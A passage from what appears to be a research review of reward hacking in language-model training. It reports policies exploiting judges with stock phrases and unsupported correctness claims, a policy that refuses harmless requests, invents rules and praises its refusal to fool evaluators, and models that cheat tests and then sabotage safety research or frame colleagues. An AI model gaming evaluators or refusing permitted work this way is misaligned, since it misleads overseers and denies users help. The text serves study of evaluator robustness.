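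The gap correlated with the panel's score in each of the four runs, with coefficients between 0.91 and 0.97. Any two curves that rise quickly and then flatten will correlate well, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, while the judge's own score peaked at or near the end of training.

Using the gap to decide when to stop training had only a small practical benefit here. Across the three policy sizes, stopping when the gap peaked lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% when stopping at the peak of the weak judge's score. The researchers had the resources for only one run per set-up, so they can't say how much these results would vary between runs.

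### Why a better judge was not enough

Even a perfectly accurate judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves out something important. To test for this, the researchers took the medical policy trained under the strong judge and had the panel compare its answers with the starting policy's. With the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of questions. Without them, the same three models preferred the starting policy on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

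| Quality | Starting policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting, had 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content had only 8.6%. Nobody can list every way an answer might mislead, so it is easier to write criteria for the facts it should mention. A policy trained on such a rubric gains reward for each extra fact that matches a criterion and loses little for a false claim.

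During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% in the first group and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% in the second. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 and contained more false claims. As answers to a given question met more of the criteria about including things, they tended to contain more false claims in total, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims. These are correlations, and the researchers did not train a policy on rebalanced rubrics to test the explanation.

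This finding also makes the HealthBench scores less reassuring, because 76.1% of the weight in HealthBench's own criteria is for including things. When the panel judged answers to HealthBench questions without using rubrics, it rated the trained policy 0.24 points lower overall than the starting policy, even though the trained policy's HealthBench score had risen by about half.

The comparison without rubrics also reflected the researchers' own standard of quality. They told the panel to count false claims and to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, accurate one. That is a sensible standard for medical advice, but no doctors compared the answers. Stronger judges reduced the damage. In GPT-5.4's ratings without rubrics, the overall decline was 2.26 points under the weak medical judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, the declines were 1.65 and 0.31, respectively.

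### Predicting which flaw a policy will exploit

Some judges have much cruder flaws. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the same stock opening phrase, with no answer after it. In training against another judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. A developer can search a judge for such flaws before training, but the search doesn't show which ones a policy will find.

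Lyu and colleagues propose that this depends on a pattern's exposure, which combines how often the policy writes it with how often the judge accepts it. Their policy wrote 256 answers per training step, so the expected number of undeserved rewards from a pattern in the first step is

exposure = 256 × P(policy writes the pattern) × P(judge accepts the pattern)

In one run, the policy asserted without support that its answer was correct, and claimed special authority for the assertion, in 2.13% of its answers. The judge accepted this 61% of the time. In another 0.59%, the policy claimed that the answer could be proved but gave no proof, and the judge accepted this 90% of the time. The exposures are about 3.3 for the first pattern and 1.4 for the second. The policy was therefore predicted to exploit the first pattern first, even though the judge accepted the second at a higher rate, and it did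 so by step 60.

The experiments used mathematics problems with known answers. The judge compared the policy's answer with the correct one. An exact checker, which was not used for reward, showed when the judge was wrong. The researchers looked for 14 kinds of pattern, including bare punctuation, unsupported claims of correctness and instructions addressed to the grader. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 problems.

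The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, produced these patterns by itself in only 19 of 174,760 answers. The researchers added them by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, in which each pattern replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the answers. They rotated these shares across three versions of the policy, so that a pattern that was rare in one version was common in another. This separates the effect of a pattern's frequency from the effect of the judge's weakness.

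The researchers then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each. They trained all three versions against each of four judges, separately on hard and easy problems (24 runs), and against each of three further judges on hard problems only (9 runs). The other three runs were controls that used a policy without added patterns. The researchers counted a pattern as exploited when the share of test answers that used it to win an undeserved reward rose by at least five percentage points in two consecutive tests.

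Policies exploited the judge in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first pattern they exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern was the one the judge accepted most often in only six runs, and the one the policy wrote most often in only two. In five runs it was neither. None of the control runs showed any exploitation.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over simpler measures in predicting whether a policy will exploit a given pattern at all. It scored an exploited pattern above an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the judge's acceptance rate. A judge's overall accuracy was misleading. One judge fine-tuned to check answers had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, yet policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from had a balanced accuracy of 93.3%, and policies exploited it in only one of three runs. Fine-tuning had made the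 judge better at assessing ordinary answers but much more likely to accept some empty ones.

Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions before ten further runs. In six of these, they added only two patterns, which together replaced 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning answers and were chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures gave different predictions. Exposure predicted correctly in all six. In the other four, a rule rejected one pattern, as a developer might do after finding a flaw, and exposure correctly predicted the next pattern in three. Blocking the original winning pattern delayed exploitation by only 10 or 20 steps, because the policy switched to another.

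### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

Before fine-tuning, the policy solved each hard problem in one or two of eight attempts and each easy problem in five to seven. In seven of the 12 pairs of runs that differed only in problem difficulty, exploitation occurred in the run trained only on hard problems but not in the run trained only on easy ones.

The way GRPO calculates advantages suggests one reason: an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when the judge accepts few others in its group. Early in training, vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard problems and 64% of answers to easy ones, which gives advantages of roughly 1.9 and 0.7. An undeserved reward therefore pushes the policy more than twice as strongly on a hard problem as on an easy one.

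A pattern also becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the average answer. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time is far above average when the judge accepts 20% of all answers, but slightly below average when it accepts 64%. On easy problems, such a pattern would become less common as honest attempts became more common. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

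The same reasoning explains why exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once a policy uses one pattern in most of its answers, the average acceptance rate approaches that pattern's own rate, and only a pattern that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. In three of the six runs with two patterns, the second pattern later took over. Its initial exposure was no more than 1.5, lower than that of any pattern exploited first.

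A clean test required adding patterns on purpose, so these experiments can't show how often exploitation would arise naturally. The researchers tested one small policy and looked for 14 patterns that others had already published. A more capable policy might find an exploit that nobody thought to measure.

### When the exploit also fools the reference evaluator

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked whether a judge is harder to exploit if it reasons before scoring. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with GPT-OSS-120B as the reference evaluator in place of people. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 164,000 answers to general requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce the scores.

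Some judges learned to output a score immediately. Others first learned to imitate the reference evaluator's written reasoning, then were rewarded in further training for getting close to its score. Each judge supplied the rewards for training three small policies for up to 1,200 steps.

When the judges didn't reason, policies followed the familiar pattern of earning almost perfect scores from them while scores from the reference evaluator rose and then fell. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the fall, but even the 14-billion-parameter judge didn't prevent the fall. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

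Policies trained under reasoning judges scored far better with the reference evaluator. Their scores never fell, rising slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. But one of these policies had stopped doing what users asked. Given a harmless request for an essay on good habits, it refused, invented a rule that forbade such essays, and added text that praised the refusal. All 100 of the answers the researchers inspected followed this strategy.

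Policies had produced manipulative answers in earlier trials, so the judges' instructions already contained safeguards against them. The researchers then rewrote the reference evaluator's instructions several times to target this strategy, but the evaluator still gave the answers high scores.

The strategy also worked on a judge outside the experiment. Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark, uses GPT-4.1 to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. A policy built from Llama-3.1-8B won about 90% of the comparisons in creative writing, more than DeepSeek-R1 or Gemini 2.5 and slightly fewer than OpenAI's o3. It won 39% on a set of difficult prompts. Another Llama policy, trained under a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 91% in creative writing and 86% on the difficult prompts, almost level with o3 on both. It added text that misled GPT-4.1 about what the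 user had asked for, which made the baseline's answer seem to miss some requirements. The policies built from the two Qwen models scored lower on this benchmark.

How could training against a small judge produce an exploit for a much larger one? The variations that Liu and colleagues tested suggest that the small judge had inherited its teacher's blind spots. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference evaluator on a fixed set of answers, corrected for chance, where 100 is perfect:

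| Judge used in training | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Overoptimised |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the reference evaluator | 89.7 | Overoptimised |
| 8B, reasoning, not taught by imitation | 86.0 | Overoptimised |
| 8B, imitating short reasoning | 79.9 | Overoptimised |
| 8B, imitating medium-length reasoning | 86.0 | Mixed |
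| 4B, imitating long reasoning | 85.9 | Very high |
| 8B, imitating long reasoning | 89.3 | Very high |

The results depended on whether a judge had learned from the reference evaluator's long reasoning, not on how often it agreed with that evaluator on fixed answers. The 4-billion-parameter judge agreed less often than the 14-billion-parameter ones did, yet its policies scored much higher. A judge that reasons like the reference evaluator probably also makes similar mistakes, so anything that fools one is likely to fool the other. Judges that made different mistakes led policies to exploits that the reference evaluator could recognise.

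Liu and colleagues describe the reasoning judges as more effective because their policies scored well with the reference evaluator. But these policies were useless to users, and the reference scores can't be used to tell which judge would have trained the most helpful policy. The result also weakens the common practice of using a reference score to check for exploitation. A falling score revealed exploitation in earlier experiments, but here the score rose fastest just as the policy was perfecting its exploit, so a rising score may not mean real progress. Mahmoud and colleagues reduced this risk by using three models from different developers, but one strategy also works on GPT-4.1, so changing the judge doesn't guarantee that exploitation will be detected.

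### Whether exploitation leads to other misconduct

A policy that exploits a judge gives bad answers to the kinds of request it was trained on. More seriously, the behaviour may generalise. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 review, suggests that a policy which has learned one shortcut can come to pursue whatever an evaluator can be made to reward, and in some cases to behave strategically, for example by pretending to share its developers' aims.

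The best-known evidence comes from a study that Anthropic published in November 2025. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) reports that models in that study learned to cheat on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training, then misbehaved on unrelated tests. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) adds that the misbehaviour included sabotaging safety research and reasoning about harmful goals. In Anthropic's study, a training prompt that described the cheating as acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, largely prevented this wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated.

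The study's rewards came largely from programs that tested code, not from learned judges, so it is only indirect evidence about the experiments above. Outsiders also can't easily check it, because they have neither Claude's parameters nor Anthropic's training tasks. Golechha and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce it with four open models and programming problems that had three known ways to pass the tests without solving the task. In one version, they described these methods in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, the model had learned about them from roughly 70,000 synthetic articles and papers.

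With the hints in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, but the wider effects were inconsistent. The largest effect was in a scenario where the model could frame a colleague for breaking the rules. One Olmo model with 32 billion parameters framed the colleague in 27% of trials, while GPT-OSS-120B showed hardly any increase in misconduct on any test. After learning from the synthetic documents, a smaller Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of trials in one run and 39% in another. Its average across six tests was much lower, at 12.8% and 10.0%, because most of the misconduct occurred in that scenario. A control model that could not cheat in training also drifted slightly towards misconduct, which makes the effect of cheating less certain.

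Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect in Llama-3.3-70B. They used 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so the policy could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before the tests ran. Misconduct rose as the policy learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to. Inoculation prompting kept misconduct close to the level of policies that hadn't cheated. This supports Anthropic's result, whereas Golechha and colleagues had found no measurable benefit from such prompts.

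They then tried to get the same protection in advance, by training the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented cheating as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended this view when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents. Its four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined misconduct scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. The documents alone had raised misconduct on one of the tests, but the difference remained without that test. A model's stated opinion of cheating therefore seems to be a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it. Language models produced all of these scores, so the scores may contain errors of the kinds described above.

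None of the three sets of experiments with judges was designed to test for this kind of spread. The success of inoculation prompting suggests that the spread depends on whether the model treats its behaviour as forbidden. Ending a program before its tests run is obvious cheating, especially when the prompt has just prohibited it. The model may not treat a medical answer that covers half of a criterion, or includes too many facts, as cheating, and training on such answers may lead only to bad medical answers. The invented rules and self-praise that fooled GPT-OSS-120B are much closer to deception, so they would be better cases for testing whether there are wider effects.

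## Retraining the evaluator as the policy changes

In the experiments of the last section, the evaluator stayed the same throughout training, so a policy that found one of its mistakes could keep exploiting it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) had already described the usual reward function as a static object that can't respond when a capable system tries to game it, and proposed making the reward function an agent too. This agent could look for situations that the learning system rates as high in reward but that a person would label as low.

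The proposal involves searching for mistakes and having a person decide what counts as one. Later methods automate the search, and most also replace the person with an answer key, a set of examples or another model. How well these methods work depends largely on how good that replacement is.

Retraining the evaluator can correct its scores but can't protect the process that computes them. Leike and colleagues distinguish reward gaming, in which an agent exploits wrong scores, from reward tampering, in which it interferes with that process. They think improving the reward model could in principle solve gaming. They also note that an agent can't necessarily show the reward model any input it likes, because it has to bring about the corresponding situation in its environment. A language model has far more freedom, since it writes the text that the evaluator reads.

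### Two evaluators that stayed fixed

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the 2017 method to nine Atari games by first having the agent imitate an expert's play. The reward model learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips lasting about 1.7 seconds. They collected 500 comparisons at the start and spread the rest over training. In most runs, a program that knew the game's score made the comparisons instead of a person.

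They then froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better in any game, even though its task should have been easier than the original because the frozen model had already learned from all the comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse, and the reward model's scores rose dramatically while the real score collapsed.

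The 2017 experiments had already shown that gathering comparisons only at the start can produce an agent that plays poorly. The later result is more worrying, because these frozen models had also learned from a successful agent's play. The new agents probably reached unlabelled situations that the original agents never encountered.

*End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a similar failure with a robot arm. The robot had to push a green object onto a red marker, and its reward was an image classifier's estimate of the probability of success. It learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output 1.0, although it hadn't completed the task. Singh explains that a fixed classifier needs examples of failure from every part of the space the robot might visit, and nobody can photograph all of those in advance.

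### Asking people about the latest behaviour

The most direct remedy is to keep asking people for labels. In their normal training, Ibarz and colleagues had an annotator keep comparing clips of the policy's latest behaviour, as in the 2017 experiments. Unlike in those experiments, they drew the clips at random instead of choosing ones on which several reward models disagreed.

With this cycle, the researchers found no persistent exploitation. Performance sometimes dropped while the reward model's scores rose, especially when some labels were wrong, but the drops were temporary. Once an exploit became common, annotators saw it and marked it down.

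When people label randomly sampled pairs of clips, they are more likely to see an exploit as it spreads. If an exploit appears in 0.1% of clips, 100 random pairs have about an 18% chance of including it. At 1% of clips, the chance is 87%. People are likely to miss an exploit while it is rare, but it does little damage at that stage. The danger is an exploit that spreads very quickly between two rounds of labelling, or one that people don't recognise.

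Fresh labels also can't correct the annotators' own mistakes. In Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, agents trained on human labels did clearly worse than agents trained on the program's labels. The annotators tended to favour clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction, and the resulting rewards trapped the agent in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019), the robot regularly showed the user the image that the classifier had scored highest since the last question, and asked whether it showed a success. The researchers also tried asking about the images the classifier was least certain about, a common choice in other fields, but this didn't work very well. The policy is trained to get high scores, so the classifier mistakes it can exploit are among the images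 with high scores rather than the uncertain ones.

### Treating the policy's own attempts as failures

People label only a tiny share of what a robot does. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) introduced VICE, a method that also learns from the unlabelled behaviour. The user supplies only examples of success, at the start. The classifier learns to distinguish these from whatever the policy has just produced, which serves as the negative examples. The policy then trains on the updated classifier, and the two steps alternate. If the policy finds a strange arm position with a high score, that position enters the next batch of negative examples and its score falls.

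Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a fixed classifier whose negative examples came from a policy acting at random. In one simulated task, a four-legged robot had to crawl to a point three metres away. On average, it ended 2.71 metres from the goal with the fixed classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. In another, a simulated arm had to push a cylinder to a target, and the average final distance was 0.25 with the fixed classifier and 0.09 with VICE. VICE also beat an exact reward for reaching the goal area on both tasks, probably because the classifier's score rises as the robot gets closer, which gives it some guidance on the way.

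The obvious difficulty is that VICE treats every attempt as a failure, including the successful ones. Suppose that half the training images come from the user and half from the policy, that all successes look alike, and that a share *q* of the policy's images show success. The best possible classifier then gives a successful image this probability of being one of the user's:

P(user's example | success) = 1 / (1 + *q*)

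The probability that the classifier assigns to a success is 1 when the policy never succeeds, 0.67 when it succeeds half the time, and 0.5 when it always succeeds. Failures always score zero, so successes still score higher. VICE also includes the policy's probability for each action in the classifier's formula, which in theory lets it recover the correct chance of success once training has converged.

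A worse problem arises if the user's examples leave out some kind of success. For example, a user might want a book placed in any free slot on a shelf but photograph it only in the left one. A book in the right slot then appears only among the policy's attempts, and the classifier learns to label it a failure. The user's images in the real bookshelf experiment showed both slots, so the experiment didn't measure how much damage such an omission would do.

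Questions to the user can help, because each success that the user confirms becomes a new positive example. Singh and colleagues' combined method needed only 80 initial images per task, whereas VICE alone can need thousands. However, the confirmed image also stays in the pool that supplies the negative examples, so the algorithm only partly corrects its label. The table shows how often a real robot succeeded after training, in ten trials of each task:

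| Task | Fixed classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The combined method took 90 minutes to four hours of practice and required 25, 50 and 75 queries on the three tasks, or one for every 250 to 500 steps. Ten trials can't establish a success rate of exactly 100%. But the combination also performed best or tied for best on three simulated tasks with five runs each, so its advantage over the fixed classifier is unlikely to be luck.

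### Searching for mistakes before the policy does

These methods rely on the policy to find the reward model's mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) instead uses the reward model to search for its own mistakes before the policy starts training. The method, REFORM, starts with an ordinary reward model trained on human comparisons. It selects the 5% of training pairs on which the model most confidently agrees with the human choice. For the prompts in those pairs, it then tries to write new answers that the model will misjudge.

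To find a good answer that gets a low score, REFORM uses a policy trained to write the kind of answer people prefer. At each step, it chooses a token that lowers the reward model's score from among the policy's most likely ones, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. REFORM counts the finished answer as a mistake by the reward model if it scores below the answer that people rejected. To find a bad answer that gets a high score, it does the reverse, using a policy trained on reversed preferences. It then pairs these answers with the original ones in the correct order of preference, adds the pairs to the training data, and trains a new reward model from scratch.

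REFORM doesn't have the new answers labelled, but assumes that an answer is good if the well-trained policy wrote it and bad if the other policy did. This risks mislabelling, because choosing tokens for their low scores may produce an answer that deserves its low score. Pathmanathan and Huang had Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 check samples, and both models mostly judged the answers to be good or bad as intended. A version that takes less compute uses the reward model to steer an ordinary policy towards good or bad answers instead of training the two policies, so the reward model's errors can affect the labels meant to correct them.

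On two datasets about helpful and harmful answers, the new reward models were better on average at handling padded answers, repeated harmful phrases and misspelled harmful words, but slightly worse at handling harmful words in capitals. On 512 unaltered test pairs from each dataset, accuracy fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other, or by about three and nine pairs. Gemini rated the answers from policies trained with the new reward models as equally good or slightly less harmful.

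This is reasonable evidence that a reward model can help find its own weak points, but weaker evidence that the result would hold over long training, because REFORM retrains the model only once and four kinds of altered text are a small sample of what a policy might produce. Pathmanathan and Huang don't claim to find every mistake, and suggest showing the new answers to people before training on them.

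### Training the two models against each other

The experiment with honest and sneaky provers in Leike's talk, described in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), also retrained the evaluator in several rounds. Each round starts by training the verifier from the same initial state on solutions to school mathematics problems. The solutions come from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each, according to the answer key. The prover then trains against the new verifier on a separate set of problems. One model plays both the honest prover, which the paper calls "helpful", and the sneaky one, depending on its prompt.

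Here the sneaky prover does the search that Amodei and colleagues had in mind, and the answer key replaces the person. Keeping solutions from earlier rounds should stop the verifier from forgetting old tricks as it learns about new ones.

The researchers tested the verifiers by training separate attackers against them. After one round of retraining, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power had no exploits that a sneaky attacker could find within 8,000 steps. Attackers could still exploit a verifier with a thousandth of that power until the fourth round. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable.

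A verifier as large as the prover failed differently, in that it didn't become more robust from one round to the next. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model so similar to itself, though they can't rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause.

The exact reward also mattered. In one variant, where a prover got the same fixed penalty for every solution that didn't fit its role, however convincing it was, the verifier didn't steadily become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly came to differ in style, so the verifier could tell them apart without learning anything about mathematics.

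In a simpler experiment, closer to ordinary training against a reward model, the researchers trained a single prover only to get high scores from the verifier, until fewer than 20% of its answers were right. They then labelled solutions from the whole run with the answer key, added them to the verifier's training data, and started again. Over successive rounds, the prover generally took longer to fall below 20%. So repeated retraining can make an evaluator more robust even without a model trained to deceive it, provided someone can correctly label what the policy has learned to do.

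### How DeepSeek trained a verifier for proofs

An answer key is little use for grading a mathematical proof, because the grader has to judge the reasoning. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to write proofs in ordinary mathematical language and a verifier to judge them without a reference solution. They collected 17,503 contest problems, had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematical experts to score a random sample of these proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, a sound one with minor errors or gaps gets 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one gets 0.

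The verifier writes a list of faults and then a score. At first, its reward was

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This left a loophole. If the experts had scored a proof 0, the verifier could earn full reward by also scoring the proof 0, even if none of the faults it listed were real.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check the verifier's criticisms. Experts scored some of the verifier's analyses on whether the faults it described existed and justified its score for the proof, and the meta-verifier learned to predict the experts' scores. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct score supported by invented faults could earn nothing. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores for proofs were no less accurate. But the researchers measured this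 improvement with the meta-verifier, so we can't tell how much of it experts would have recognised.

The generator has to write a proof and then assess it in the same format as the verifier. Its reward, if the format is right, is

0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment)

The self-assessment is graded on how close its score is to the verifier's and on whether its criticisms pass the meta-verifier's check. If the verifier gives a proof 0, the generator gets no reward for rating it perfect and up to 0.24 for explaining what is wrong. If the proof is right and the generator rates it as right, the reward is 1. Before this training, the generator tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find faults.

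### Labelling proofs without experts

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and new expert labels took longer to produce. Shao and colleagues gradually automated the process:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof *n* times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault *m* times, and the analysis stands if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least *k* confirmed analyses give the lowest score that any analysis gave, the proof gets that score.
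4. If no reported fault survives the checks, the proof gets 1.
5. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

The new labels then train the next verifier. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling completely.

Analysing each proof many times works because one real fault is enough to reject a proof, and checking a reported fault is easier than finding it. Suppose the verifier notices a certain kind of fault in only 5% of its analyses. In 64 independent analyses, it will notice the fault at least once 96% of the time. So even a verifier that rarely spots the fault can produce fairly reliable labels for training a better one.

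The same arithmetic shows why the verifier needs checking. If it reports a nonexistent fault in 5% of its analyses of perfect proofs, 96% of perfect proofs will have at least one such analysis. If the meta-verifier wrongly confirms 5% of these analyses and one confirmed analysis is enough to label a proof faulty (*k* = 1), about 15% of perfect proofs get the wrong label. Requiring two confirmed analyses reduces this to about 1%, but the procedure then misses or discards more of the proofs with real faults.

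### Results and graders

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and analysed each one 64 times. It then revised the best of them for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 analyses. The tests included the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO) and the Putnam, an American undergraduate contest:

| Test | Result | Grader |
|---|---|---|
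| IMO 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Unnamed mathematical experts |
| CMO 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on a fifth | Unnamed mathematical experts |
| Putnam 2024 | 11 of 12 solved, 118 of 120 points | Unnamed mathematical experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | DeepSeek's own experts |
| 91 problems at the level of China's high-school league | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five fields | DeepSeek's own verifier |
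| 31 problems from the IMO 2024 shortlist | Scores rose with repeated revision | DeepSeek's own verifier |

The first two contest results are at gold-medal level, and the best human score on the Putnam was 90. The last two rows deserve much less weight because the generator, unlike its competitors, had trained to satisfy this verifier.

The contest results are also the best evidence about the verifier. Choosing the highest-scoring proof from a large, repeatedly revised pool tends to bring out an evaluator's mistakes. Yet the proofs that passed all 64 analyses held up when experts marked them, and on the problems it couldn't fully solve, the model usually identified the real faults in its own proofs. There were only 24 problems, all of a familiar type, and no independent body marked the results, but a badly exploited verifier would probably have done much worse.

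### Correction or drift

The reward formula allows the two models to end up agreeing on wrong proofs. Suppose the verifier overlooks a fatal fault and gives a proof a score of 1. If the generator also rates the proof as perfect, it can get the full reward of 1. If it correctly points out the fault and gives itself 0, it gets only 0.76. Training therefore teaches the generator to predict the verifier's score, which helps with honesty only where the verifier is right.

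Automatic labelling can make such a blind spot permanent. In the example with 64 analyses and *k* = 1, if the verifier detects a kind of fault 5% of the time, proofs that contain it are almost always labelled correctly, and retraining should make the verifier better at detecting it. If the verifier detects the fault 0.1% of the time, about 94% of the proofs that contain it are labelled as perfect, and retraining teaches the verifier to accept them. The turning point is a detection rate of about 1.1%, at which half the labels are right. Rewarding a model for its own most common answer has a similar effect, and led to collapse in the experiments described earlier. DeepSeek's procedure works at much lower detection rates, because a correct objection doesn't have to be the most common opinion. But more analyses don't help with a fault that the verifier never detects.

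One model learned both to verify and to check criticisms, and each new generator started as a copy of the verifier. Kirchner and colleagues had difficulty with a verifier as large as its prover, which suggests that this similarity between the three roles could be a weakness. However, their sneaky prover was rewarded for deception, while DeepSeek's generator benefits from deception only when it happens to work.

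Theory doesn't settle whether joint training converges on correct judgements. Kirchner and colleagues prove that their game has a stable solution exactly when there is a verifier that the helpful prover always convinces of correct solutions and that no prover can convince of a wrong one. But the proof lets the prover be any function, and they say that neural networks aren't guaranteed to find such a solution efficiently. VICE has a natural stopping point, when the classifier can no longer tell the policy's results from the user's examples, but those results are then only as good as the examples.

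Information from outside the two models keeps these methods from drifting. Ibarz and colleagues' annotators, and the users who answer a robot's questions, supply it throughout training and can object to new behaviour. In the prover-verifier game, any solution the prover invents can be labelled using the answer key, but only for problems whose answers are known. VICE without questions and REFORM rely on human judgements made before the policy started training, so nobody judges new kinds of behaviour as they appear. DeepSeek began with expert scores for proofs and for criticisms, but by the last two rounds experts only checked the quality of the automatic labels. Shao and colleagues say that these labels agreed well with the experts' judgements, but give no figure. They also don't report a run with a fixed verifier, so it isn't clear how much of the final result came from retraining it.

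## Limiting and detecting exploitation of a fixed evaluator

Retraining an evaluator takes a steady supply of reliable labels, which many projects don't have. Their developers have to train the policy against a fixed evaluator, whose mistakes stay the same throughout the run. They can still look for those mistakes beforehand, change how they use the scores to train the policy, and watch for signs that the policy is exploiting the evaluator.

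### Testing the evaluator on the policy's own answers

Benchmark accuracy is an unreliable basis for choosing an evaluator, because it has repeatedly failed to predict how training turns out. Gupta and Joshi give two more examples. xVerify, a model that compares mathematical answers, is far more accurate than the rule-based checker Math-Verify, yet using it for rewards improved the policy by only 0.8 points. In another study, a policy exploited a process reward model that had withstood attacks computed from its own gradients. When the researchers reworded the policy's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

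One recommendation is to measure the evaluator's false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. This means sampling the policy's answers to the training prompts, having people or a stronger model label them, and counting each kind of mistake.

A sample of ordinary answers will miss rare exploits. In the experiments on exposure, one pattern that the researchers added appeared in 0.59% of answers, so a developer would need about 500 answers for a 95% chance of seeing it. Before the researchers added any, such patterns were so rare that catching one would have taken about 27,500 answers.

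Developers can also attack the judge directly. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which single symbols or stock opening phrases won approval 80.6% of the time on average from Llama-3-70B, 66.8% from Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6% from GPT-4o. In another study, a search of each judge's own likely outputs found short strings with false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. Those rates are an upper limit, since more realistic additions to an answer fooled judges built from Llama 27.5% to 58% of the time and those built from Qwen and Gemma at most 23% of the time. Developers can then calculate each string's exposure to decide what to fix first.

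The researchers then fine-tuned a judge to reject the strings their search had found. Over ten training runs, the average number of false positives fell from 655 to 42, and the repair prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. But a new search still found strings that fooled the repaired judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. The test used only one pairing of policy and judge, so it's hard to say how long such a repair would last against a policy that is better at finding exploits.

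### Combining several evaluators

If one evaluator misses a certain kind of flaw, a second might catch it. The simplest way to combine a group of evaluators, called an ensemble, is to average their scores. A more cautious way is to take the lowest score, so that an answer does well only if every evaluator gives it a high score.

Suppose three evaluators all give a correct answer 0.8, while a flawed answer gets 1.0 from one of them and 0.1 from the other two. The flawed answer's mean score is 0.4 and its minimum is 0.1, so ranking by either one puts the correct answer first. If all three evaluators make the same mistake and give the flawed answer 1.0, its mean and minimum are both 1.0, and the ensemble is no better than a single evaluator.

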